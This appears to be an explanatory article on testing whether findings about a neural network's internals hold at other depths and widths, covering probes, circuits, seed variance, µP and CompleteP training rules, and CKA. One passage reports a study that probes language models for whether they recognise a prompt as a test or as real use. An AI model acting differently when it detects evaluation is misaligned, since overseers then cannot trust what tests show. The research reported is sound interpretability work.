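# Whether findings about a neural network's internal structure hold at other depths and widths, and how to test it

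## Depth, width and findings about a network's internals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts using examples. It computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) to each sum, and outputs the results as a new list. Each entry in this list is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units in a layer.

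Researchers who study the internals of trained networks usually analyze one network of one depth and one width. They find, for instance, that a certain layer separates nouns from verbs, or that a few components copy a name from earlier in a sentence. Such a structural finding describes the network's internals, not its accuracy or outputs, and it may not hold for a network with twice as many layers or half as many units per layer. A size check tests whether it does by repeating the analysis on networks of other depths and widths.

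### Counting layers and units

In a fully connected network, the simplest design, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu, Pu and colleagues, 2017) defines depth as the number of layers, including the output layer but not the input layer, and width as the number of units in the widest layer.

Most image networks are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters across the picture, each filter produces one channel (a map of where its pattern occurs), and width means the number of channels. ResNets, a common type, also have residual connections, which add the input of a short stack of layers to its output, so the stack modifies its input instead of replacing it. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) made ResNets deeper by adding layers to each of the network's stages,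 and wider by adding channels. A ResNet's stated depth counts only its convolutional layers, but they analysed every intermediate output, and there are many more of these, so "layer 20" can mean two different places in the same network depending on which count is used.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out a layer's work as two additions, which together give

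*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the vector on entry to layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what the attention step adds, and *m*ₗ is what a small fully connected network adds after it. Width is the length of *h*, the same at every layer. The running total is the residual stream, a term that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working side by side. Each head assigns the token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and adds in a mixture of what it reads there. Larger models usually have more of everything: the three Pythia language models that Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, examined have 12, 24 and 32 layers, with 12, 16 and 32 heads in each.

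Training starts from random weights, and the seed fixes that starting point. Two seeds give two different networks of identical shape.

A layer's representation is the matrix of its activations on a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Layers of different widths have matrices with different numbers of columns, so researchers cannot compare them column by column. Instead, they use scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare how two layers arrange the same inputs.

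A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations to see what information a weighted sum of units can recover. As Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, a probe can miss information that is present, and its success does not show that the network uses what it recovers. Researchers test for use with ablation, in which they remove or replace a component's activation and measure what changes downstream. Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers, and Venkatesh ablated single heads.

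### Four kinds of finding

Some findings concern how layers arrange inputs, not what particular units do. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of layers with nearly identical representations in large ResNets, a pattern they named block structure.

Other findings concern what single neurons or features respond to. A feature is a unit, or a direction in activation space, that responds to an identifiable property such as a curved edge. A third kind concerns which components form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. One much-studied circuit completes "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary", and certain attention heads in it copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

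Finally, a finding may state which algorithm the network computes. For example, when a text contains A followed by B and then A again, many transformers predict B by finding the earlier A and copying what came next. Typically, one head marks each token with its predecessor and another, the induction head, uses that mark to copy B, but the description of the algorithm would still be correct if different heads implemented it.

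Some kinds of finding hold across model sizes better than others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a circuit described as "layer 3, head 1, then layer 4, head 2" may not recur even in the same model trained from a second seed. Researchers have to restate the circuit in terms of what its heads do before they can test whether it holds at another size.

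In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues made universality, the idea that similar features and circuits appear across different models, a founding claim of circuit research. They wrote that researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features if universality were true in the strongest sense, but would have to study a few important models one at a time if it were mostly false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists universality as an open question.

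### What "holds at another size" can mean

Suppose linear probes are trained on each layer of a 12-layer network to detect whether a sentence's subject is plural. The probes do little better than chance on layers 1 to 5 but succeed from layer 6 on. A researcher then trains a 24-layer network and asks whether the finding holds, which could mean any of five things.

| Reading of "holds" | Prediction for 24 layers | What would count against it |
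|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | Readable from layer 6 | A clearly different starting layer |
| Same relative depth (layer divided by total) | Readable from layer 12 | A clearly different starting layer |
| Same distance from the output | Readable from layer 18, with six layers still to come | A clearly different starting layer |
| Same trend | Unreadable early, readable late, with the change at any layer | Readable from the first layer, or never |
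| Same algorithm | The same intermediate steps in the same order, at no particular layer | Different steps leading to the same concept |

A result at layer 12 would thus confirm the finding on one positional reading and refute it on the other two. In general, for a concept that appears at layer *ℓ* of *L*, the three readings place it in a network of depth *L′* at *ℓ*, at *ℓL′/L* and at *L′ − (L − ℓ)*. These predictions are easiest to tell apart when the concept appears near the middle of the network. If it had appeared at layer 11 of 12, the predictions for a 24-layer network would be 11, 22 and 23, and ordinary variation between seeds could make the last two hard to distinguish. When only width changes, all three readings give the same layer. A larger parameter count does not always mean more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025)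 lists 28 layers for both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen 2.5.

Nearly every reading holds in some real network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected image classifiers of several depths and found that probes came close to the network's final accuracy at about the fourth layer, however many layers followed, which fits the reading of a constant layer number. In their ResNets, probes reached 95 per cent of final accuracy at layer 13 of 18 and at layer 20 of 34, which fits none of the positional readings.

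The language model BERT comes in 12-layer and 24-layer versions. Tenney and colleagues saw a "stretching effect" between them, with information about a given linguistic task at roughly the same relative depth in both. According to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), sentence structure is easiest to recover from layers 6–9 of the smaller model and 14–19 of the larger. Matching layers by relative depth would give 12–18 for the larger model, and matching them by distance from the output would give 18–21, so relative depth is closer but not exact. The larger BERT is also wider, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Csordás and colleagues found the same stretching in Qwen 2.5. They trained linear maps from every layer of a 28-layer model to every layer of a 48-layer one, and the maps worked best between layers at equal relative depth.

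The relative depth of a finding can also change greatly with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, probed for whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. In Qwen 2.5 models, the best layer was at relative depth 0.96 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.97 with 3 billion, 0.56 with 7 billion, 0.02 with 14 billion and 0.03 with 32 billion. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the distinction earlier and more abstractly. But the best probe in the 14-billion model may have picked up little more than which words occur in test prompts. That model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 is the first layer, and Manek took activations before each layer's attention step. The probe therefore worked on token vectors that the network had not yet combined.

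A trend that doesn't depend on exact values can hold across model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the features that respond to a sentence with those that respond to altered versions of it. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, changing the sentence's script left more features in common than changing its language.

A finding can also hold across model sizes in the sense that a structure appears at the same point in training. Trott examined this in nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appeared after about a thousand training steps in every size, but their layer varied between sizes and even between seeds of the same size. When the layer already varies between seeds, a difference between sizes is weak evidence that size is the cause.

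### Why a finding can fail at another size

Some structure depends on the network's size relative to its training data. With the full training set, Nguyen and colleagues saw block structure only in their wider and deeper ResNets, but when they cut the training set, narrower networks developed it too. A researcher who studied only one small network trained on the full set would have found no block structure, which would be correct for that network but not for the larger ones.

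Depth may also affect which solution a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined small transformers that can learn different rules that give different predictions only on unfamiliar inputs. It found that the number of layers affected which rule a model learned, while the number of heads had no significant effect.

A finding about one model's internals may not hold in another model, even if the two are equally accurate. In *Derivational Probing* (2025), two BERT models of different sizes preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 and 983 of 1,000 cases. But the smaller model tended to fail when it formed the sentence's large-scale structure too early, and the larger model when it did so too late.

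The usual concern about width is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other. Papers disagree about whether superposition gets worse as models grow. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports the hypothesis that it is worse in larger models, which may hold more features. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, assert that larger models gradually give each feature its own direction. Both could be right about different networks, because superposition depends on the number of features relative to the width.

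Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Venkatesh found that circuits were spread over many heads in Pythia but concentrated in a few in Qwen 2.5, and attributes this to Qwen's heads sharing some of their weights. The two families also differ in training data and recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

Much of the detailed work on circuits uses small and mid-sized models, because inspecting heads one by one becomes infeasible in large ones, and researchers hope that the results carry over. Upadhyay and colleagues, at the company Martian, propose regulation that would require developers of the largest models to release small versions, with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parameters, for outsiders to study. They argue that safety and interpretability methods transfer reliably from small models to large ones. But the interventions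 on activations that they cite were transferred between models that differ in size by a factor of at most 8, while their proposal requires transfer across factors of 20 to 200. Results on circuits also give reason for caution. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), circuits from a small model helped predict those of a larger one, but this worked best from 1 to 3 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family and less well over larger differences in size.

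*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a safer approach by measuring interpretability at many model sizes and extrapolating the trend. Its fits predicted the loss (prediction error) of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats, but gave only bounds for the interpretability scores.

### A conjecture about what depth and width do

A theory of what depth and width each contribute would help predict which findings should change with size. Lu and colleagues offer an often-repeated candidate in the closing paragraph of their paper. They write that designers should tune depth and width together because "the depth may determine the abstraction level" while "the width may influence the loss of information in the forwarding pass" (as the input travels through the layers).

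The sentence is an aside that gives a reason for studying width. Both of its claims are hedged, and the paper proves neither. The paper doesn't define abstraction level or loss of information. Its theorems are about which functions ReLU networks of limited width can approximate. Its experiments train narrow networks to imitate wider ones with random weights, and they measure the output error without examining any hidden layer.

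The conjecture can still be tested. If it is true, adding layers should produce concepts that the shallower network lacks, and removing units should destroy information that the wider network keeps. The stretching that Csordás and colleagues observed fits poorly with the first prediction, since it suggests that a deeper model takes the same steps in smaller increments. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) likewise attributes much of the benefit of depth in language models to many similar layers averaging out one another's errors. However, *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a version of the first prediction for networks without non-linear functions. In these networks, abstraction in the final layer rises with depth, provided that the training targets are more abstract than the inputs and that the layers stay balanced during training.

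## Choosing and training the networks to compare

To test the effect of depth, a researcher needs networks that differ in depth and as little else as possible, and the same goes for width. This is hard to arrange because changing a network's depth or width also changes its number of weights, the computation needed to train it, and its best learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights).

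### The steps of a size check

Testing whether a finding holds at other network sizes starts with a prediction that could turn out to be false. "The network recognises plural subjects about halfway through" is too vague. A usable prediction is that a linear probe at half the network's depth will detect plural subjects with accuracy within three percentage points of the original network's. This specifies what to measure, where in the network the finding should hold, and how much the accuracy may differ. If the researcher writes the prediction down before training anything, nobody can later choose whichever interpretation of position fits the results.

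The researcher then varies depth with width fixed, and width with depth fixed. If the original network has 12 layers of 512 units, the others could have 6 or 24 layers of 512 units, and 12 layers of either 256 or 1,024 units. These five shapes cannot show whether depth and width interact, for instance whether extra layers matter only in narrow networks. Testing for an interaction requires all nine combinations of the three depths and three widths.

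The variants should include networks smaller than the original, since a finding may depend on a minimum size that the original exceeds. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case, from a study of how the wiring between layers affects accuracy. In a network with 5 layers of 512 units, the team sorted the units into 64 groups, let only certain pairs of groups exchange signals, and used the same wiring throughout the hidden layers. They trained 3,942 different wirings, with five seeds each, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best wiring was sparse, with an error rate of 32.05 per cent, against 33.34 per cent for full connection. Accuracy also changed smoothly with two properties of the wiring: the average number of steps between two groups, and how often two neighbours of a group are neighbours of each other.

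You and colleagues then compared 52 of the wirings in networks of other shapes. Much the same wirings did well at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, and the results at 7 layers matched those at 5. At 3 layers, wirings that had done well tended to do badly. You and colleagues suggest that sparsely connected groups need more rounds to share their information, and a 3-layer network uses the wiring only once because its input and output layers keep their full connections. At 11 layers, no region of wirings stood out. Testing only wider networks and 7 layers would have made the relation look general.

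The researchers imposed the wiring in this example, and imposed wiring is different from structure that a network learns. When You and colleagues trained a fully connected network and kept only its strongest connections, the resulting graph had moved closer to the successful wirings but did not match them.

### Telling size from seed

A difference between sizes is hard to interpret without knowing how much networks of the same size differ between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in small language models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes in the Pythia family, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run had a different seed, which set both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The paper uses the standard deviation across seeds as its measure of stability.

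Accuracy mostly varied little between runs, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and finished well below the rest. A researcher with a single run at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these, and might have blamed the model's size for the result. None of the smaller sizes had such outliers, so repeating runs only at those sizes would not have revealed the problem. Runs with similar accuracy also disagreed on many answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between two seeds was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

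The comparison is simple arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, a researcher fixes the width, trains networks from five random seeds at each of three depths, and probes each network for plural subjects halfway through its layers.

| Layers | Probe accuracy for five seeds (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71, 75, 73, 70, 76 | 73.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 (original) | 81, 84, 79, 83, 83 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
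| 24 | 85, 80, 84, 82, 84 | 83.0 | 2.0 |

The uncertainty in a difference between two means is its standard error,

√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation at each size and *n* the number of seeds. Between 12 and 24 layers this gives √(4/5 + 4/5) ≈ 1.3 points, which is more than the observed difference of 1.0. Between 12 and 6 layers it gives about 1.4 points, and the observed difference of 9.0 is more than six times as large. With five seeds per size, a difference has to be about 2.3 standard errors to pass the usual 5 per cent test. The finding therefore fails at 6 layers, and there is no sign of a change at 24. With one seed per size, the researcher might have drawn 79 and 85 and announced that depth helps, or 84 and 80 and announced the opposite.

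Failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. With five seeds per size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between 12 and 24 layers runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points, which is slightly too wide to confirm the prediction of "within three points". Ten seeds per size with the same means and spread would narrow the interval to between −0.9 and +2.9 points, which would confirm it.

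### What to hold equal

Networks of different shape cannot match in everything. There are four obvious quantities to hold equal, and each choice leaves others free to vary.

| Held equal | What still differs |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Depth and width together |
| Accuracy or loss | The amount of training |
| Training data | Parameters, compute and usually final accuracy |
| Compute | The amount of data, or the other dimension of the network |

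Matching parameter counts defeats the purpose of a size check, because a deeper network then has to be narrower. A transformer of width *N* with *L* layers has roughly 12*N*²*L* weights, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back, so doubling the depth doubles the weights and doubling the width quadruples them. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of about 1.5 billion parameters, with shapes that ranged from 32 layers of width 1,984 to 179 layers of width 832. That suits a study of how best to use a fixed budget, but if a circuit appeared in only one of those two models, nobody could tell whether depth or width was responsible.

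Matching compute causes a similar problem. You et al. adjusted layer widths to keep each network's computation within 0.5 per cent of the fully connected baseline, so their sparse networks were also wider than their dense ones.

Comparing networks at equal accuracy is useful when a structure might accompany better performance rather than larger size. The researcher uses an earlier checkpoint of the larger network, when its loss equals the smaller network's final loss. However, the networks have then had different amounts of training, and some structures appear at a fixed point in training, as Trott found for certain attention heads.

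Training all the networks on the same data is usually the best default. The larger network still has more capacity per example, which can affect the results. For example, block structure in image networks depends on network size relative to the training set. If the researcher also saves checkpoints, the same runs can be used to compare the networks at equal loss. A finding that holds in both comparisons is hard to attribute to either the amount of training or the level of performance.

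A transformer layer's width is the number of heads times the size of each head, so widening a transformer also involves choosing whether to add heads or enlarge them. Dey and colleagues fixed the head size at 64, so their wider models had more heads. Other researchers fix the number of heads and make each one larger. The two methods test a claim about which heads form a circuit differently, because only the first changes the number of heads.

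### Why ready-made families are not enough

Training dozens of networks is expensive, so researchers often use model families that others have trained. Depth and width seldom vary independently in these families. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes increasing both in a fixed ratio as a common strategy.

Pythia is the best-known model family made for research on networks' internals. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size and about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 checkpoints per model. This controls the data very well, but it controls depth and width less well, as six of the eight models show.

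| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.2 |

Across the three models that Venkatesh compared (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B), the numbers of layers and heads increase, width grows more than fivefold and the learning rate falls to a fifth. Any of these differences could cause a change in the circuits.

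Some pairs come closer to isolating width or depth. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, but the larger is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also differ in width, and both have 32 layers and 32 heads. For depth, the 1.0B and 1.4B models share a width of 2,048 and have 16 and 24 layers, but the deeper one has twice as many heads, each half the size. The learning rate differs within every pair, and no pair has a full seed baseline because the repeated runs of van der Wal and colleagues stop at 410 million parameters. These pairs are good for a first test that needs no new training, and a surprising result is a reason to train a proper set of variants.

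### Lazy training and feature learning

Even two networks that differ only in width may not be comparable, because width can change how a network learns. In feature learning, training substantially changes how the hidden layers respond to inputs. In lazy training, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting point. A lazy network can still fit the data by combining the random features it started with, but its hidden layers barely change. A structural finding from a network that learned features is unlikely to reappear in a lazy one, and the training recipe would be responsible for the failure.

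Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, show with a short calculation how width produces this change. Take a fully connected network of width *N* whose output is

*f* = (α/√*N*) *w* · φ(*h*)

where *h* holds the values in the last hidden layer, φ is a function such as ReLU, *w* holds the output weights and α is a constant. With learning rate η, training changes the output at a rate proportional to ηα². To keep that rate the same for every α, the researcher sets η = η₀/α². The hidden values then change at a rate of about

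ηα/√*N* = η₀/(α√*N*)

With the standard choice of α = 1, hidden values change more slowly as the network gets wider. They change a quarter as fast in a network 16 times as wide, and not at all in the limit of infinite width. Setting α = 1/√*N* cancels this slowdown, so hidden layers learn at the same rate at every width.

Widening the network while keeping the usual settings causes the opposite problem. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates it with a network that has one number as input, *n* hidden units and one number as output, *f*(*x*) = *V* · *U* *x*. In the standard setup, the entries of *U* have variance 1 and those of *V* have variance 1/*n*, which gives outputs of a sensible size at first. One training step adds a multiple θ of *U* to *V*, so the new output contains the term θ(*U* · *U*)*x*. Because *U* · *U* is a sum of *n* squares, each about 1, a single step with a thousand hidden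 units changes the output by about 1,000θ*x*. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to width prevents this but makes the network lazy.

### Rules for changing width

A parametrization is a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates when a network changes size. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, aims to make every layer learn at a rate that does not depend on width. For a network *m* times as wide as a base network, *Tensor Programs V* gives these rules:

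| Weights | Variance of initial values | Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Unchanged | × *m* | Unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷ *m* | Unchanged | ÷ *m* |
| Output | ÷ *m*² | ÷ *m* | ÷ *m* |

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, or with a variant of it. Standard practice divides the variance by *m* for both hidden and output weights and leaves every learning rate unchanged. In transformers, µP also divides attention scores by the size of a head instead of its square root.

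In the toy network, µP gives *V* a variance of 1/*n*² and a learning rate of 1/*n*, so the troublesome term becomes θ(*U* · *U*)*x*/*n*, which is about θ*x* at any width.

In the *Tensor Programs V* tests of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under standard practice shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest. Under µP, the best rate did not shift. Retuning the learning rate at each width is only a partial remedy, because different layers need different corrections. In a wide transformer with standard settings, a rate low enough to keep the outputs stable leaves the token vectors almost untrained. A researcher who studied the early layers of such a model could mistake the results of this undertraining for an effect of width.

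Two networks that share a best learning rate may still differ internally, however. *Tensor Programs V* points out that, as networks get wider, the best settings stop changing while the function the network learns is still changing considerably. µP removes one known cause of differences, but the researcher still has to measure those that remain.

### Rules for changing depth

Increasing depth causes more training problems than increasing width. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) studies transformers that predict the spectra of stars, changing one dimension at a time from a reference model with 8 layers and a width of 64. Adding layers beyond the fourth at first helped as much as adding width, but training became unstable sooner.

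The proposed rules for transformers scale down what each block (an attention step or a small fully connected network) adds to the residual stream:

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *L*⁻ᵅ *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ)

Here *F*ₗ is the output of block *l*, *L* is the depth and α lies between ½ and 1. At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are random and partly cancel, so their sum grows as √*L*. α must be at least ½ to offset this growth. If α were above 1, the weight updates needed for training would grow with depth.

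Dey and colleagues argue for α = 1, which they name CompleteP, because any smaller value makes very deep networks lazy. They show this with a block that has two weights and adds *L*⁻ᵅ*W*₂*W*₁*h* to the stream. For the whole network to learn at a steady rate, each weight's update has to be of order *L*ᵅ⁻¹. Changing one weight at a time then has an effect of order *L*⁻ᵅ × *L*ᵅ⁻¹ = 1/*L*. The product of the two changes, which is the non-linear part, has an effect of order *L*⁻ᵅ × *L*²ᵅ⁻² = *L*ᵅ⁻². The ratio of the second effect to the first is *L*ᵅ⁻¹, which equals 1 at every depth if α = 1. If α = ½, the ratio is 1/√*L*, so going from 4 layers to 64 cuts it to a quarter, and each block comes closer to lazy training.

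With Adam, the learning rate for hidden weights is therefore multiplied by *m*ᵅ⁻¹ in a network *m* times as deep, in addition to the width rule. (The exponent is 1 − α in one sentence of the paper, but α − 1 in both its table of rules and its derivation.) Under CompleteP the exponent is zero, so the rate doesn't change with depth.

Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with α = 1. They also compared models of different shapes at 1.5 billion parameters. Under µP, which corrects only for width, the 179-layer model's loss was 0.084 higher than the 32-layer model's. Under CompleteP the gap was 0.044, so about half of the apparent disadvantage of the deep, narrow shape came from the training recipe.

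The same objection applies to other comparisons. *The Depth Delusion* (2026), whose subtitle recommends wider transformers over deeper ones, compares 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers, all trained with the same peak learning rate. If that rate suited the shallow models better, the deep ones would have done worse because of the learning rate rather than depth itself.

Researchers disagree about whether α has to be exactly 1. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, corrected some details of CompleteP and found, with three seeds per setting, that the best learning rate also carried over across depth with α = ½. Their largest model even had a slightly lower loss with ½. They point out that Dey and colleagues' public code departed from the published rules for one of Adam's constants, which might explain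 the disagreement. Their experiments concern loss and don't show whether the two values of α produce the same internal structure. The laziness argument is a reason to think they may not, at least in very deep networks, so anyone running a size check across depth should state which value they used and ideally try both.

### How far internals agree across width

Vyas and colleagues ran the main test of whether networks of different widths are similar internally when µP keeps the training regime from changing with width. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in a thousand classes. They also trained 4-layer transformers to fill in missing words in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2-style models on web text. They kept depth fixed within each task and used the same number of heads in all the Wikitext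 transformers. The main experiments used little or no repeated data. They counted a property as consistent if its values settled into a narrow range beyond some width, and checked this by comparing each network with the next wider one and with the widest.

The width a network needed to match wider ones depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, ResNets with 128 channels matched wider ones through a full pass over the data. ImageNet required about 512 channels, and Wikitext-103 required a width of about 4,000. Networks of these widths are commonly used.

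Beyond those widths, the agreement went well past the loss. Networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test examples. Several internal properties agreed too:

- The distribution of values across the units of a layer. In the ResNets it started out as a bell curve and changed shape during training, and it changed to nearly the same shape at every width.
- The feature kernel, a table of how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs. By CKA, the kernels of narrower networks approached those of the widest as width increased.
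- The attention patterns in the transformers, meaning how much each token draws on every other.
- The sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply it curves around the current weights, and even the small fluctuations in loss from one batch to the next early in training.

None of this held under the other parametrizations tested. In a small image network set up so that wide versions become lazy, wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse. Among transformers with standard settings, the widest failed to learn at all at the chosen learning rate. A comparison across widths that uses standard settings could therefore show a failure that µP would have prevented.

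The agreement weakened in three circumstances. Narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up with the widest. The divergence began earlier on harder tasks. It also grew when data was repeated. When the researchers trained for many passes over 200,000 images, training loss differed between widths even among the widest networks, although the differences on test images nearly vanished. When half of a set of 50,000 images had wrong labels, some groups of narrow networks even outperformed groups of wide ones.

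Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks are not just noisy versions of wide ones. They split the shortfall in narrow networks' performance into variance, which averaging the outputs of many networks with different seeds removes, and what they call the bias of narrower width, which remains. At narrow widths the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones.

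They trace the bias to what each network finds easy to learn. In the lazy setting, where the mathematics is tractable, the loss after training time *t* is

Σₖ *c*ₖ² exp(−2λₖ*t*)

where each *k* is a pattern that the network can learn, λₖ is how fast it learns that pattern, and *c*ₖ² is how much of the task the pattern makes up. The speeds λₖ were nearly the same at all widths. But in narrow networks, more of the task fell on the slow patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a fast pattern with λ = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.1, and that the slow one makes up 10 per cent of the task for a wide network and 20 per cent for a narrow one. At *t* = 2, the wide network's loss is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.670 ≈ 0.08, and the narrow network's is 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.670 ≈ 0.15. All narrow networks share this handicap, whatever their seed, so averaging them leaves it in place. An analysis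 of the trained ResNets on CIFAR-5m found the same pattern. For a size check, this means that extra seeds at a small width are no substitute for a larger width.

These results are the best reason so far to expect findings about whole layers to hold across width. Vyas and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to induction heads, but they did not test this or compare individual neurons, features or circuits. They also kept the amount of training fixed as width grew. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and because agreement between widths fades with training, it may be weaker between such models.

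Van der Wal and colleagues later covered more seeds and full language-model training, but they used Pythia models, whose depth and width change together. They trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, at many checkpoints. Probe accuracy followed almost the same course over training at every size from 14 to 410 million parameters, with an average correlation of 0.99. The amount the probes themselves changed between checkpoints had a correlation of 0.94 across sizes. These figures overstate the similarity somewhat, because they pool all seven tasks, and any two models that start untrained and do worse on the same tasks will correlate strongly. Larger models also reached higher final accuracy. Each probe used a weighted mixture of all layers, so the results cannot show whether the information was at the same relative depth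 in each model.

Van der Wal and colleagues divided training into phases using statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, and tested whether phases defined on a small model could explain the final accuracy of the ten 410M runs. Phases from the 31M, 70M and 160M models explained at least 96 per cent of the variation, largely by separating the two failed runs from the rest. Phases from the smallest model, at 14M, explained only 18 per cent.

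## Measuring similarity between networks of different shape

Suppose a researcher has trained one network with 256 units per layer and another with 1,024, and wants to know whether their middle layers do the same thing. Pairing units one to one cannot work, because at least 768 units in the wider layer would have no partner. Even at equal width, the numbering of units is arbitrary, since swapping two units in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. A single unit in the narrow network may also correspond to a combination of units in the wide one.

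Two layers can receive the same inputs even if their widths differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this to compare them, with a method borrowed from neuroscience. The method measures how similar one layer's responses to each pair of inputs are, does the same for the other layer, and then compares the two sets of similarities.

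### Deriving linear CKA

Let *X* and *Y* be two layers' representations of the same *n* inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. The products *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ are both *n* × *n* matrices, whatever the widths of the layers. The entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the centered activations for inputs *i* and *j*, and it is large when the layer responds to them similarly.

To compare the tables, multiply matching entries and add up the results:

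Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ = tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ) = tr(*Y*ᵀ*XX*ᵀ*Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, which stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* is proportional to the covariance between one unit of *Y* and one unit of *X*. Comparing similarities between inputs therefore amounts to adding up squared covariances over all pairs of units, with no need to decide which unit matches which. Dividing by the size of each table gives linear centered kernel alignment:

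CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

This is the cosine similarity between *K* and *L* when each is written out as one long list, and it lies between 0 and 1.

In an example with four inputs, *X* has the single column (1, −1, 1, −1), and *Y* has that column and a second one, (1, 1, −1, −1). Then *Y*ᵀ*X* has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ is 4, and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66. CKA is 16/(4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71.

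Multiplying *Y*'s second column by 3 leaves the numerator at 16 but raises ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ to √(4² + 36²) ≈ 36.2, so CKA falls to 0.11. Yet *Y* still contains *X* exactly, and a linear probe could recover *X* without error both before and after the change.

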